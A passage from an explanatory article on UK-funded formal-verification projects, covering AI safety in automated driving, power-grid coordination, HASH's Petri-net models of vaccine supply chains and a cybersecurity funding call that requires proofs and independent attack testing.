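Projects from the first applications call included a University of York study, funded with £460,000, of how advanced AI models could work safely in automated driving, using simulated environments. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026, dealt with coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. According to the University of Oxford, a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting learning methods that could do this. If so, some companies would want such guarantees, although the claim comes from a team funded to provide them. The project descriptions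 give aims but no results.

*Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes the start-up HASH's work on drug supply chains. In 2025, HASH held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. It found that much of the reasoning behind decisions, including when people could bend a rule, was in experts' heads. HASH then worked with Oxford researchers and others to turn the processes into mathematical models. The interviews give some idea of how much work a world model takes before anyone can start a proof, even in an industry with extensive written procedures.

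Dei Vilkinsons of HASH describes the resulting models in a notebook published by the research lab Ink & Switch. The models are Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A token can represent a batch of vaccine that moves from a factory to a lorry to a warehouse while its temperature changes continuously. This makes the model a hybrid system like the car, but with random events added.

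Some of his safety rules are as concrete as those in rail. For example, the system must never deliver a batch that has failed its checks or is still awaiting them. Another rule forbids moving stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one. A computer can check this once someone has ranked the destinations, but during a shortage that ranking may be the most contested decision. Holding a doubtful batch in cold storage is a reasonable fallback, but only for a short time, because vaccines expire and patients are waiting.

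The team has released its modelling software, Petrinaut, as open source, and HASH uses it in its product. Vilkinsons reports no measurements from a verified controller running a real supply chain, so the project's clearest result so far is that people can build such models.

The newer cybersecurity work combines proof with the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends. Teams have to state their threat models and assumptions, give machine-checked proofs of their software's key security properties, and then let a separate team attack the software. ARIA puts the call at £20 million, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the current round. Ammann's programme has said it will announce the winners of the earlier round in the coming months. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has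 not decided whether to open another call that year.
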